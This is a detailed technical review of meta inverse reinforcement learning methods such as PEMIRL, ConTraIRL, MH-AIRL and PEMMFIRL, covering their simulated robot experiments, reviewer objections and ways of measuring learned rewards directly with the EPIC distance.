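The most recent work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026), studies how to choose the environments for demonstrations. Its method first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then uses the current reward estimate to find the environment where another demonstration would add the most information. Up to logarithmic factors, the transfer error after n rounds is proportional to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In experiments, the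 method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it too relies on a restricted family of rewards.

PEMIRL's training data has the opposite structure. Its tasks have different rewards and the same dynamics, while most of these results require the same reward under different dynamics:

| Result | What it requires | Does it apply to PEMIRL? |
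|---|---|---|
| Many rewards fit one policy (Cao and colleagues) | One expert in one environment | Yes, to each task |
| A state-only reward is recoverable (Fu and colleagues) | Deterministic dynamics, linked states, full knowledge of the policy | At best to training tasks |
| Transfer after a small change (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | One expert, accurate data | Possibly, but not obviously to a moved wall |
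| Two experts identify the reward (Rolland and colleagues) | One reward, different dynamics or known discount rates | No |
| Choosing environments speeds up learning (Villin and colleagues) | One reward, a choice of dynamics, known features | No |

SMILe's walker experiment had the right kind of data, with one reward and 50 different bodies. But SMILe doesn't keep a reward, so it could not take advantage of this.

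### Training a fresh agent on a learned reward

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* that an ambiguous reward often can't train a new agent even in the original environment, where it should be able to. They divided the reward into a known part for the task, such as closing a drawer, and an unknown "common-sense" part for how the agent should behave while doing it. For the unknown part, they used two simple rules for a simulated robot arm, one setting a target speed for its hand and the other a target size for its actions.

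A version of AIRL was first trained on 60,000 expert trajectories from a single task. The agent that was trained alongside the reward learned the desired behaviour, but a new agent trained on the final reward did not, even though the task and the target were the same. For the speed rule, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was only 0.18.

The failed retraining is stronger evidence than the low correlation, because shaping can lower the correlation without doing any harm. At AIRL's optimum, the task reward and the learned part add up to the logarithm of the expert's policy, and that sum should have been enough to train a new agent in the same environment. Something other than the ambiguity in the theory must therefore have caused the failure.

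Fu and colleagues had already noted a likely cause. During training, the reward only has to guide the current policy, so it can lose the signal that guided earlier, worse versions. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so it needs that signal. Training the reward on runs from earlier policies as well, as both AIRL and PEMIRL do, reduces the problem. The failure isn't inevitable, since PEMIRL's frozen reward did train new policies in the moved-wall maze.

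Glazer and colleagues then trained on more varied data, using experts for five targets of the same task, such as five positions of a drawer. New agents trained with the resulting reward reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on new targets, but only 20% to 50% on different tasks. For the rule on the size of the actions, the results were 90% to 92% on new targets and 43% to 63% on new tasks. Neither rule depends on the task, so an ideal learner would have transferred both easily.

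Finally, they trained on six tasks with five targets each and tested on a task that was not among them:

| | Average hand speed | Average action size |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.81 | 2.95 |
| Fresh agent, task reward and learned reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Fresh agent, task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |

The correlation with the true reward for speed rose to 0.88, and the agents still completed the task in about 99% of attempts. With several tasks, a reward that depends on the details of one task no longer explains all the demonstrations, so training favours a reward based on what the demonstrations share.

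This is encouraging for the shared part of PEMIRL's reward, such as staying upright or getting round obstacles. It is less informative about the part that depends on m, because Glazer and colleagues supplied the task rewards. When they used a multi-task version of AIRL that had to learn the whole reward, the agents succeeded in only 64% to 68% of attempts, even though the method also received demonstrations of the test task. PEMIRL's maze tasks also differ only in where the goal is, so they are more like the five drawer positions than like six different tasks.

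### Separating the dynamics from the goal

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) varies both the dynamics and the goal during training, which provides the kind of data the two-expert theorems require. The test pairs a goal and dynamics that each appeared in training, but not together. For example, a simulated robot that was trained on a goal only with low friction may have to pursue it with high friction.

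ConTraIRL has two encoders, each of which turns a state into a vector. Training the dynamics encoder pulls together the vectors of expert states that share dynamics, even if their goals differ, and pushes others apart. Training the goal encoder instead groups states that share a goal, even if their dynamics differ. Both encoders also distinguish between phases of the task, such as standing, walking and running. One part of a state's reward measures its similarity to the average expert state with the same dynamics and phase, and the other measures its similarity to the average expert state with the same goal and phase. For a new combination of dynamics and goal, the two averages can come from different training environments.

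Gui and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and measured the true return as a fraction of the expert's:

| | Ant | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ConTraIRL with a single encoder | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Best competing method | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Two encoders clearly help within this design, but the best competing methods came close without them. When only the dynamics varied, ConTraIRL did no better than an earlier method with a single shared representation. Its advantage was larger in a simulation of a robot that feeds people, gives them drinks or scratches an itch. With new combinations of obstacles and goals, it succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 31% for the next best method.

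The encoders did not fully separate the dynamics from the goal. A small classifier could identify the dynamics from the dynamics encoder's output with 94.8% accuracy, but it could also identify the goal with 43.6% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

ConTraIRL also needs information that PEMIRL does not. The environment supplies labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase, and in the main tests the system also received 20% of the states from one expert run in the target environment. On the half-cheetah, the return was 0.95 with 20% of these states, 0.53 with 10% and 0.04 with none. The reward for a new combination therefore did not come from the training environments alone. The method also trains the target policy together with the encoders, so a good return doesn't show that the finished reward could train a new agent from scratch. Because every test goal had already appeared in training,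 ConTraIRL never had to infer a new goal from a demonstration, whereas PEMIRL does.

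## What PEMIRL's experiments on held-out tasks show

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in simulation by running the learned policy on new tasks in the environment it was trained in, and by training new policies on the inferred reward after changing the environment. Nearly all the evidence that PEMIRL infers a new task's reward comes from the second test, in a single maze.

### Four simulated domains

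All the experiments ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is common in robotics research.

- *Point maze.* A point has to get round a barrier to a goal. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal, with a penalty for moving too fast.
- *Ant.* The four-legged robot has to walk forward or backward. The true reward grows with the distance it covers in the right direction without flipping over.
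- *Sweeper.* A robot arm sweeps an object to a goal. The true reward is minus the distance from the sweeper to the object, minus the distance from the object to the goal.
- *Sawyer pusher.* A simulation of the Sawyer, a commercial robot arm, pushes a mug to a goal. The true reward is similar to the sweeper's.

The maze, sweeper and pusher domains each have 100 meta-training tasks and 30 held-out tasks, which differ in goal position. The ant domain has only two tasks, moving forward and moving backward, so its test tasks are also its training tasks. Yu and colleagues trained the expert policies in every domain with TRPO on the true reward.

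Yu and colleagues knew of no earlier method that could learn many tasks from unlabelled demonstrations in complex continuous control, so they adapted existing methods as baselines. One baseline is the original AIRL, trained on all the demonstrations pooled. Meta-IL infers m from a demonstration and clones the expert's actions. Meta-InfoGAIL does the same but also trains in the environment against a discriminator. That discriminator takes the state and action but not m, which matters when it is used as a reward.

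### Running the trained policy on new tasks

For policy generalization, each method that uses m gets one demonstration of a test task, while pooled AIRL runs its policy without one. The table gives average returns over five runs. The percentages place each return on a scale from random behaviour (0%) to the expert (100%).

| | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |
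| Pooled AIRL | −18.15 (72%) | 127.61 (18%) | −152.78 (51%) | −51.56 (66%) |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 (97%) | 218.53 (27%) | −89.02 (82%) | −28.13 (94%) |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 (95%) | 871.93 (91%) | −87.06 (83%) | −27.56 (95%) |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 (95%) | 846.18 (88%) | −74.17 (89%) | −27.16 (95%) |
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |

On the maze and pusher tasks, the three methods that use m differ by less than the spread between runs. PEMIRL clearly leads only on the sweeper task, where it is 13 points ahead of Meta-InfoGAIL and the spreads are 5 to 7 points.

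Pooled AIRL gets far up this scale without any information about which goal is meant, so its return is a better baseline than that of random behaviour. PEMIRL closes 83% of the gap between pooled AIRL and the expert in the maze, 85% on the ant, 77% on the sweeper and 87% on the pusher, so its policy clearly makes good use of the demonstration.

These results do not test whether PEMIRL inferred a reward. Meta-IL reaches 97% in the maze without learning one. PEMIRL's conditional reward f is not used in the test either, so deleting it after meta-training would leave every number in PEMIRL's row unchanged. The reward helped train the policy, but cloning also contributed.

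Poor walking is a more likely explanation for Meta-IL's 27% on the ant than a failure to infer the direction from the demonstration, because Meta-InfoGAIL infers m in a similar way and reaches 91% after practising. The return alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A policy that infers the right direction but walks badly could score 27%. So could one that walks as well as the expert but goes the wrong way in 39% of its runs, if going the wrong way loses as much return as going the right way gains.

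### Training new policies after the environment changes

To test reward adaptation, Yu and colleagues reused two changes from the original AIRL experiments: a moved wall and a disabled ant. According to their project page, each change comes after the demonstration, so the wall blocks the demonstrated route and the ant can't use the demonstrated gait.

| | Moved-wall maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
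| *Trained policy, no further practice* | | |
| Meta-IL | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| *New policy, trained on the learned reward* | | |
| Pooled AIRL | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| *Expert* | −5.37 | 331.17 |

Meta-IL is the best baseline in both environments. PEMIRL's reward closes 84% of the gap between Meta-IL and the expert in the maze, and 50% on the ant.

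The most informative comparison is between PEMIRL's two rows. Both apply the same inference network to the demonstration, so the old and new policies have the same source of information about the goal. In the moved-wall maze, the old policy scores −28.93 and the new one −9.04. A reward that only favoured the demonstrated route would have sent the new policy into the wall as well. PEMIRL's reward must therefore depend on where the agent ends up, separately from how it gets there, which is why reward adaptation is the better evidence.

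The comparison with the other methods is less informative because the ones that fail in the maze probably fail in the same way. They all score between −28.61 and −29.72, and the videos from Yu and colleagues show Meta-IL's policy stuck at the wall. Trained policies get no practice in the new maze and have no reward to practise on, so they have little chance of finding another route.

Pooled AIRL and Meta-InfoGAIL do train new policies, but neither reward takes m as input, and Meta-InfoGAIL's output, like GAIL's, becomes uninformative as training converges. Without m, neither reward could have identified the new goal, even if its training had gone perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a reward with information about the goal outperforms rewards without it, but it doesn't compare PEMIRL with another way of giving the reward that information.

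Averaging over the goals may not fully explain why pooled AIRL fails in the maze. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained AIRL in the single-goal version of the maze, where there is nothing to average. With a state-only reward, the policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished AIRL reward scored −27.3 in the original maze and −22.7 after the wall moved. These returns are not much better than pooled AIRL's.

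This result also conflicts with the original AIRL paper, in which Fu and colleagues found that policies trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues suggest that their AIRL reward was reasonable on the steps its own policy took, but not on the different steps a new policy takes. PEMIRL may have partly avoided this problem because its tasks vary the goal and, in the examples on the project page, the starting point too. Its policy therefore visits more of the maze during meta-training, so the discriminator can correct the reward in more places. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, some of PEMIRL's success comes from better coverage of the maze rather than from inferring m.

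The disabled-ant experiment tests whether a learned reward still works on a changed body. It does not test inference on a new task, because both running directions appear in meta-training and the inference network only has to recognise which one the demonstration shows. A classifier and two stored rewards would be enough for that. New policies trained on PEMIRL's reward earned 46% of the expert's return. The single-task AIRL of Fu and colleagues, which only had to learn to run forwards, earned 41% of the return from training on the true reward. The experts in the two papers differ, but handling two directions does not seem to have made the reward worse.

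The maze is the only experiment that combines a new goal with a changed environment. The sweeper and pusher experiments each have 30 held-out goals, but Yu and colleagues report no reward adaptation results for either.

### How new is a held-out goal?

A reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper thought that the environments required "fairly minimal" generalization, because the test tasks are presumably close to some of the training tasks. A rough calculation for the maze supports this. The floor measures 60 by 100 cm. If 100 training goals lie at random across it, the one nearest to a new goal is about 4 cm away on average. If all the goals lie in the half beyond the barrier, the average distance is less than 3 cm.

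If a system only recognised the nearest training goal and used the reward for that goal, a new policy would still go round the moved wall and stop a few centimetres from the right place. It would do far better than a policy stuck at the wall. PEMIRL's new policies score 3.67 points below the expert, and stopping slightly off the goal might account for some of that gap. Yu and colleagues report only returns, so we can't tell how far from the goal the policies stopped.

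The most direct evidence about the learned reward comes from plots that Yu and colleagues made of it across the floor, for several goals that were not in the training set. The reward increased toward the goal and showed little sign of being shaped by the old barrier. But they did not measure how far each peak lay from the true goal, or compare that with its distance from the nearest training goal.

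As with SMILe's ant, training on goals in one area and testing on goals in another would distinguish the two explanations much better. The published paper has no such test. It also still has only two ant tasks, although the same reviewer had pointed out that these require no generalization.

### Objections to the baselines and the training data

The reviewer also called the baselines somewhat weak, since none was equipped for the changed environments, but accepted that there were few alternatives if PEMIRL really was the first method of its kind for continuous control. A second reviewer complained that the adaptation results only showed PEMIRL beating methods that failed completely, and that some of those failures were to be expected.

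In their defence, Yu and colleagues reasonably argue that one-shot imitation produces only a policy, which can't use further attempts to improve, and that being able to improve is the main benefit of inferring a reward. The failure of the imitation methods illustrates this benefit, but it is little evidence of how accurate PEMIRL's reward is, because any reward that leads round the wall would beat a policy that can't learn.

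The second reviewer also objected that the wall never moves during meta-training. If its position varied randomly, m might encode the wall as well as the goal, and the trained policies might cope with new mazes without any reward. Meta-IL's failure would then be due to the experimenters' choice of training mazes.

The point about the training data is fair, but it isn't clear that training with random walls would make Meta-IL succeed. In the adaptation test, the wall moves after the demonstration, so an m that encoded the wall would describe its old position and could mislead the policy. To find the new route without practice, the policy would have to sense the wall or learn a general habit such as feeling its way along obstacles. SMILe's walkers did adapt to unfamiliar bodies, but each demonstration came from the same body that the policy then had to control.

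Random walls would also be a problem for PEMIRL, because its theory assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics. A convincing test would vary the walls for every method and let the policies observe them. Yu and colleagues did not add such an experiment.

The objections did not put the paper's acceptance in doubt. The meta-reviewer called it a good contribution and asked Yu and colleagues only to check the spelling and look at two related papers. The second reviewer said Yu and colleagues' responses had been very useful in assessing the work.

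### The experiments added in reply

Yu and colleagues answered several of the reviewers' questions with new experiments, all in the moved-wall maze. They removed the mutual information term, changed the size of m, and made the dynamics random.

| Setting | Return |
|---|---|
| PEMIRL, m is one number | −10.58 ± 1.27 |
| PEMIRL, m is three numbers | −14.13 ± 1.21 |
| PEMIRL, m is five numbers | −15.41 ± 1.40 |
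| PEMIRL, random dynamics | −17.39 ± 0.84 |
| Meta-IL, random dynamics | −30.58 ± 4.17 |

The reviewer asked what happens if m has the wrong number of dimensions. Yu and colleagues say the correct number for the maze is three. PEMIRL beats the best baseline's score of −28.61 with each of the three sizes tested, and they conclude that it is robust to the choice of size.

The best result comes from the smallest m, which is surprising because a position on a flat floor has two coordinates, and a smooth code can't fit both into one number. Perhaps one coordinate matters much more for the return, for instance if the goals are spread mainly along one direction. A good return in this maze then wouldn't require recovering the whole goal. Alternatively, a smaller m may have less room for incidental details of the demonstration, which could make the reward more reliable. Measuring the new policy's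 error separately in each direction would help decide between these explanations.

The reviewer asked for random dynamics because noise makes an expert's path less informative about its goal. With random dynamics, PEMIRL still beats Meta-IL by 13 points. Meta-IL scores only about 2 points lower than in the deterministic maze, where it was already failing.

The paper reports two different results for PEMIRL in the deterministic maze, −9.04 in the main results and −14.13 in both ablation tables that include the standard version, so it is unclear how much the noise lowers PEMIRL's score. The drop is 8 points from the first figure but only 3 from the second. The two figures differ by about 5 points, more than four times the reported spread of either, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference in the paper, on the project page or in the notes to their released code.

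The two figures may differ because the ablations, which were additional runs for the reviewers, used less training or different settings. Another guess is that the main experiment used a one-number m, since that version's −10.58 is the closest to −9.04. PEMIRL's reward beats the baselines with either figure, but the share of the gap between Meta-IL and the expert that it closes falls from 84% to 62%.

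The reviewer also asked whether results improve with more demonstrations of the same test task, which the published paper doesn't test. This experiment would have been useful because extra demonstrations can correct a poor estimate of m but can't repair f. If the return had stayed at −9.04 with ten demonstrations, the remaining error would probably have been in f or in the training of the new policy.

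### Simpler rewards and mismatched demonstrations

In the maze, a simple rule that sets the reward to minus the distance from the demonstration's last position might do as well as PEMIRL. It requires no meta-training, inference network or adversarial training. The expert ends its run at or near the goal, so the rule reproduces the true reward almost exactly, apart from the penalty for speed. A new policy trained on this reward would probably come close to the expert's −5.37 and so beat PEMIRL.

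Such a result would show that a system can pass the test while taking little from the new demonstration. PEMIRL would still have value, because it had to learn from unlabelled recordings that every task is about reaching a place, whereas a person who writes this rule already knows that. The same shortcut works in the other domains. For the sweeper and the pusher, the object's last position shows the goal. For the ant, the run ends far off in the demonstrated direction, so a disabled ant, which moves more slowly, could be rewarded for heading towards that end point.

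To test whether PEMIRL infers the expert's purpose or only reproduces the demonstration's end point, the experiments would need tasks whose last state is not the goal. An expert could touch a point and return to the start, or take a detour to avoid part of the floor. The last-position rule would fail on these tasks, so success on them would be much stronger evidence that PEMIRL infers a purpose.

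The experiments also lack a baseline that trains AIRL on the single demonstration of the new task, with the wall in its original place, and then trains a new policy on the resulting reward after the wall moves. Yu and colleagues' version of AIRL pools the training tasks and never uses the new demonstration, so it can't show how useful that demonstration is without meta-training. If single-demonstration AIRL matched PEMIRL, the hundred training tasks would have reduced the practice needed on each new task but not improved the reward. It would probably do worse, since AIRL performs poorly with one demonstration on simulated robots, but the maze is a much easier problem. The size of the difference would measure what PEMIRL learned from the other tasks.

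A mismatched demonstration would test how much the inferred reward depends on the task. PEMIRL would infer a reward from a demonstration of goal B, and a new policy trained on that reward would be scored on goal A. A large drop in score compared with a correct demonstration would show that the reward is specific to the goal, while a small drop would mean that most of the return comes from what all the tasks have in common. The videos of the disabled ant give informal evidence that the reward depends on the demonstration, because the ant moves forward after one demonstration and backward after the other. For the maze, once Yu and colleagues had a finished policy for each of several held-out goals, they could have run this check with almost no extra work by scoring each policy on the other goals' true rewards.

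A stricter version of the test would replace the demonstration with one of the nearest training goal. If the new policy did just as well on the held-out goal, the original result would not be evidence that PEMIRL does more than recognise a familiar task.

### Measuring the reward directly

All these checks judge a reward by the behaviour of a policy. Gleave and colleagues argue that this can make a good reward look bad if the reinforcement learning fails, or a bad reward look good if its mistakes don't show in the test environment. For example, a user may prefer state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the state the user likes least.

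Their alternative is the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two rewards without training a policy. It first removes the effect of shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the expectation averages over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the second term in this formula cancels the part with Φ(s′) and the third cancels the part with Φ(s). The last term removes what is left, which is a constant.

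The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that rescaling a reward, adding a constant to it or shaping it doesn't change the distance. This suits PEMIRL, whose f can differ from the true reward in all of these ways and still be correct.

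Gleave and colleagues also proved that a distance near zero guarantees a small loss from using the learned reward, even under different dynamics, provided that the chosen steps cover what the trained policies do. But with γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward, so a moderate distance guarantees almost nothing.

The distance was a better predictor in practice. In the single-goal maze, Gleave and colleagues compared AIRL with two methods that get more direct information, one that fits the reward to labels of the true reward and one that learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories.

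| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to labels | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

They calculated the distances in the original maze, and these still predicted which rewards would work after the wall moved.

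The choice of steps can hide a serious error. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward that equals the true one except near a remote spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on steps from random behaviour and practically zero on the expert's steps, because neither policy goes near the spot. Mixing the two kinds of behaviour raised the distance to 0.40, and new policies trained on this reward failed, as the larger distance suggested they would.

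*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains that removing the shaping requires evaluating the learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values may be inaccurate. The formula pairs states at random, including pairs that no single step could connect. For PEMIRL, a large distance could therefore come from the reward's values on impossible steps, which would never affect a policy.

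Even so, the distance could help show whether PEMIRL does more than recognise a familiar task, which the returns don't establish. For each of the 30 held-out goals, one could compare f, given the inferred m, with the true reward for that goal and with the true reward for the nearest training goal. If f were consistently closer to the held-out goal's reward, the answer would be yes. Goals a few centimetres apart have very similar rewards, so this would need precise estimates and many goals.

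The comparison would take little effort because it needs no new policies. Yu and colleagues have released a pretrained reward model for the maze and scripts for plotting the reward and training a new policy on it. Their usage notes cover only the maze, so repeating the comparison for the robot arms would probably require meta-training PEMIRL again.

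## Extending the task variable to sequences of skills and to populations of agents

PEMIRL assumes that each demonstration comes from one agent pursuing one goal. Two later methods keep its inference network and conditional reward but each relax part of this assumption. MH-AIRL, which Jiayu Chen and three colleagues introduced in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), learns long tasks made up of subtasks, such as a series of kitchen chores. PEMMFIRL, which Yang Chen and colleagues first published in March 2024, learns the rewards of large populations whose members affect one another. Both methods outperformed their baselines, but neither was shown to infer an unfamiliar task from a demonstration.

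### One variable for the task and one for the skill

A demonstration of four kitchen chores contains four quite different behaviours. PEMIRL's policy would have to learn them all as a single rule. MH-AIRL splits the policy into two levels. At each step, a high-level policy looks at the state s, the task variable m and the skill z from the previous step, and picks a skill z′. A low-level policy then picks the action:

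π(z′, a | s, z, m) = π_high(z′ | s, z, m) × π_low(a | s, z′, m).

The task variable stays fixed for the whole run, while the skill can change at any step. Several tasks can use the same skill, so demonstrations of one task also help with the others.

AIRL applies to sequences of skills almost unchanged, with the pair (s, z) as the state and (z′, a) as the action. The discriminator is still exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), and the policy's reward is still f − log π. If the high-level policy keeps its current skill with probability 0.8, and the probability of pushing left under that skill is 0.5, then π is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The bonus −log π is 0.92, of which 0.22 comes from the choice of skill and 0.69 from the action.

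The reward f therefore scores the choice of skill as well as the visible behaviour. Nobody recorded which skill the expert used, so part of the learned reward depends on labels the system inferred.

### Tying the skills to behaviour

The low-level policy could ignore z, just as PEMIRL's reward could ignore m. To prevent this, Jiayu Chen's team add a *directed information* term,

Σ I(x₀:ₜ ; zₜ | z₀:ₜ₋₁, m),

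where the sum runs over the steps t and x₀:ₜ contains the states and actions so far. Each part measures how much the behaviour up to step t reveals about the current skill, beyond what the task and the earlier skills already reveal. Later behaviour doesn't count, because the agent chooses a skill without knowing the future.

As with PEMIRL's mutual information, the exact quantity is out of reach, so training raises a lower bound. For each step, the bound is

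E[log q(zₜ | x₀:ₜ, z₀:ₜ₋₁, m)] + H(zₜ | x₀:ₜ₋₁, z₀:ₜ₋₁, m).

A second inference network q supplies the left-hand part, which is high when q gives the correct skill a high probability. The right-hand part is the entropy of the high-level policy. With two equally common skills and a q that always gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the step contributes 0.588 nats, as in the two-task example for PEMIRL. If the policy uses only one skill, q can give it a probability of 1, but the entropy is zero and so is the total. The entropy part thus discourages the policy from collapsing into one skill.

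MH-AIRL also keeps PEMIRL's mutual information term for m, but it draws m from a known distribution, whereas PEMIRL has to draw it from a distribution inferred from the demonstrations. In MH-AIRL, the term also trains the policy directly through a bonus, as in InfoGAIL, which avoids PEMIRL's separate gradient for the reward. But the policy now maximises f plus bonuses for recognisable behaviour, so it is less clear what f alone has recovered.

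### Filling in the missing labels

The discriminator needs values of m and z for the expert's steps, and the demonstrations contain neither. MH-AIRL fills them in with a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing hidden labels and learning from the guesses:

1. Draw values of m and run the two-level policy, recording its skills.
2. Train both inference networks to recover m and the skills from these runs.
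3. Apply the networks to the expert demonstrations, drawing one m for each demonstration and one skill for each step.
4. Update f through the discriminator, treating these guesses as true labels.
5. Update both levels of the policy, then start again.

*Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (2021) used a similar alternation for skill labels in its Option-GAIL method, and MH-AIRL extends it to the task variable. Jiayu Chen's team showed that the procedure optimizes a lower bound on the likelihood of the demonstrations. The procedure can group the demonstrations sensibly, but its numbering of the groups need not match the numbering a person would choose.

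The system has five networks, and the team named this complexity as its main limitation. After careful tuning, they updated the policy three times and the inference networks ten times for every update of the discriminator.

### Long tasks for robots

The experiments covered four simulated domains:

- *Half-cheetah.* The robot speeds up to half of a target speed, slows to a stop, and then reaches the full target. The task variable determines the target.
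- *Walker.* The robot moves at speeds of 2, 0 and 4 in turn. The task variable changes its mass.
- *Ant.* The robot reaches a goal by way of a corner, moving first along one axis and then along the other.
- *Kitchen.* A robot completes four out of seven subtasks, such as moving a kettle or opening a cabinet, in a set order. There are 24 such sequences.

The kitchen demonstrations came from people, and the others from agents trained on purpose-built rewards. Jiayu Chen's team compared MH-AIRL with PEMIRL, SMILe and MAML-IL, which adjusts a cloned policy with demonstrations of each new task. They trained each method five times, and MH-AIRL had the highest returns on test tasks in all four domains, with the largest margins on the ant and in the kitchen.

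The team had to reimplement the baselines. One author, writing as LucasCJYSDL on the released code's page, *Multi-task Hierarchical AIRL*, called this "quite challenging" and said the team followed the original pseudocode and settings where possible. Liu and Zhang later took their version of PEMIRL from this code.

The H-AIRL ablation measures how much the task variable m matters. It keeps the skills but removes m from every network, along with the network that infers m and the mutual information term. MH-GAIL keeps m and replaces AIRL with GAIL. Option-GAIL and DI-GAIL are earlier methods with skills but no task variable.

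| | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 376.55 | 399.95 | 1,593.17 | 400.00 |
| MH-AIRL | 292.79 | 357.59 | 1,530.82 | 352.59 |
| MH-GAIL | 211.32 | 268.92 | 1,064.78 | 212.13 |
| H-AIRL, no task variable | 126.85 | 225.48 | 533.80 | 83.97 |
| Option-GAIL | −44.89 | 132.01 | 383.05 | 204.73 |
| DI-GAIL | 56.77 | 225.22 | 328.06 | 131.79 |

Without m, the ant's return falls from 96% of the expert's to 34%, and the kitchen return from 88% to 21%. A large drop is unsurprising, because nothing in H-AIRL indicates which goal or sequence the experimenters want. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the mutual information term, which would require a version that keeps m as an input and drops only that term.

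MH-GAIL is close to Option-GAIL with a task variable added, yet in the kitchen the two scored 212 and 205, a difference well within the spread between runs. Adding the task variable m is evidently not enough if the rest of the system can't use it.

### A task variable supplied at test time

For the test task, MH-AIRL receives the task variable itself instead of a demonstration, and the experimenters describe PEMIRL and SMILe as receiving it too. No method then has to infer the task variable from a demonstration, the step that makes PEMIRL and SMILe one-shot methods. MH-AIRL's lead is evidence that skills help with long tasks, but not of which method best infers the task from a demonstration.

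For a supplied value of m to be useful, the system must also use the same code for m as the experimenters. Unlabelled demonstrations can't ensure this, because PEMIRL's networks can use any code that they share. On the half-cheetah, m is a single number from a symmetric bell curve, so a mirror-image code that swaps the values for high and low speeds fits the demonstrations just as well. In the kitchen, m is one of 24 labels, and any renumbering fits.

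A system that numbered the tasks itself would usually carry out the wrong kitchen sequence, but MH-AIRL earned 88% of the expert's return, so it probably received some information about the true labels during training. Jiayu Chen's team state that the demonstrations do not include the task variable but that the robots' states do, and they don't explain how both can be true.

It is also doubtful that the kitchen tasks were new, although the team write that the demonstrations contain none of the test tasks. A label that never occurred in training carries no information about which four subtasks to do, so a policy given such a label could hardly score 88%. The ant experiment is better evidence of generalization, because m there encodes the goal's position and a network can interpolate between positions.

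None of these tests uses f after training. Jiayu Chen's team derived a version of f that splits into a reward and a shaping term, as in AIRL, and argued that the reward could transfer to new dynamics, but they reported no test of this. The reward would still take the skill as an input, so a new agent could use it only if its skills had the same meanings.

MH-AIRL discovered four skills from demonstrations of a point agent moving horizontally or vertically to 100 goals, one skill for each direction. An agent that started with these skills learned to reach goals in two new layouts much faster than agents that started from scratch. The experimenters supplied the reward for those goals, so the experiment tested the reuse of behaviour.

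### When everyone's behaviour matters

PEMMFIRL applies PEMIRL's objective to *mean field games*, which model a very large number of similar agents. Each agent responds to the population's distribution over states, written μ, rather than to each other agent separately. In one of the simulated tasks, a virus spreads among people who can go out or keep their distance. A healthy person who goes out catches it with a probability of 0.81 times the share of people infected, so the risk is about 24% when 30% are infected.

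The demonstrations come from an equilibrium. Each agent's policy is the best response to the population distribution μ, with the usual bonus for randomness, and μ is the distribution that results when every agent follows that policy. All the agents in one game share the same task variable m.

The conditional reward becomes f(s, a, μ, m). Evaluating f requires μ, but μ depends on the policy, which depends on f. Yang Chen's team avoid this circularity by estimating μ from the demonstrations. For a single task, they could count the recorded agents in each state at each time. With several unlabelled tasks, they weight each trajectory by q(m|τ), the probability that it belongs to task m. This is easiest when m takes only a few discrete values, as PEMMFIRL requires.

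Take four trajectories, of which the first two show an infected agent at some moment and the last two a healthy one. If q gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for task A, the estimated infected share for A is 1.8 out of a total weight of 2, or 90%. For task B it is 10%. If q can't tell the tasks apart and gives 0.5 throughout, both estimates are 50%. A bad inference network thus distorts the population that the reward takes as input, as well as the task variable. (The published formula leaves out the division by the total weight, so its estimates for a task add up to that task's probability instead of 1.)

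The likelihood of the demonstrations depends on the estimated μ, and therefore on q, so its gradients also reach the inference network. In PEMIRL, q lacks this training signal. In principle, the signal could train q to separate the tasks even without the mutual information term, but Yang Chen's team did not test this with an ablation.

### Two values, both familiar

Each of the three simulated tasks has two possible values of m:

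| Task | What the agents decide | What m sets | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Go out or keep their distance | Cost of keeping a distance | 0.5, 1 |
| Malware | Do nothing or pay to remove an infection | Base cost of being infected | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Investment | Whether to improve a product | Cost of investing | 0.2, 0.5 |

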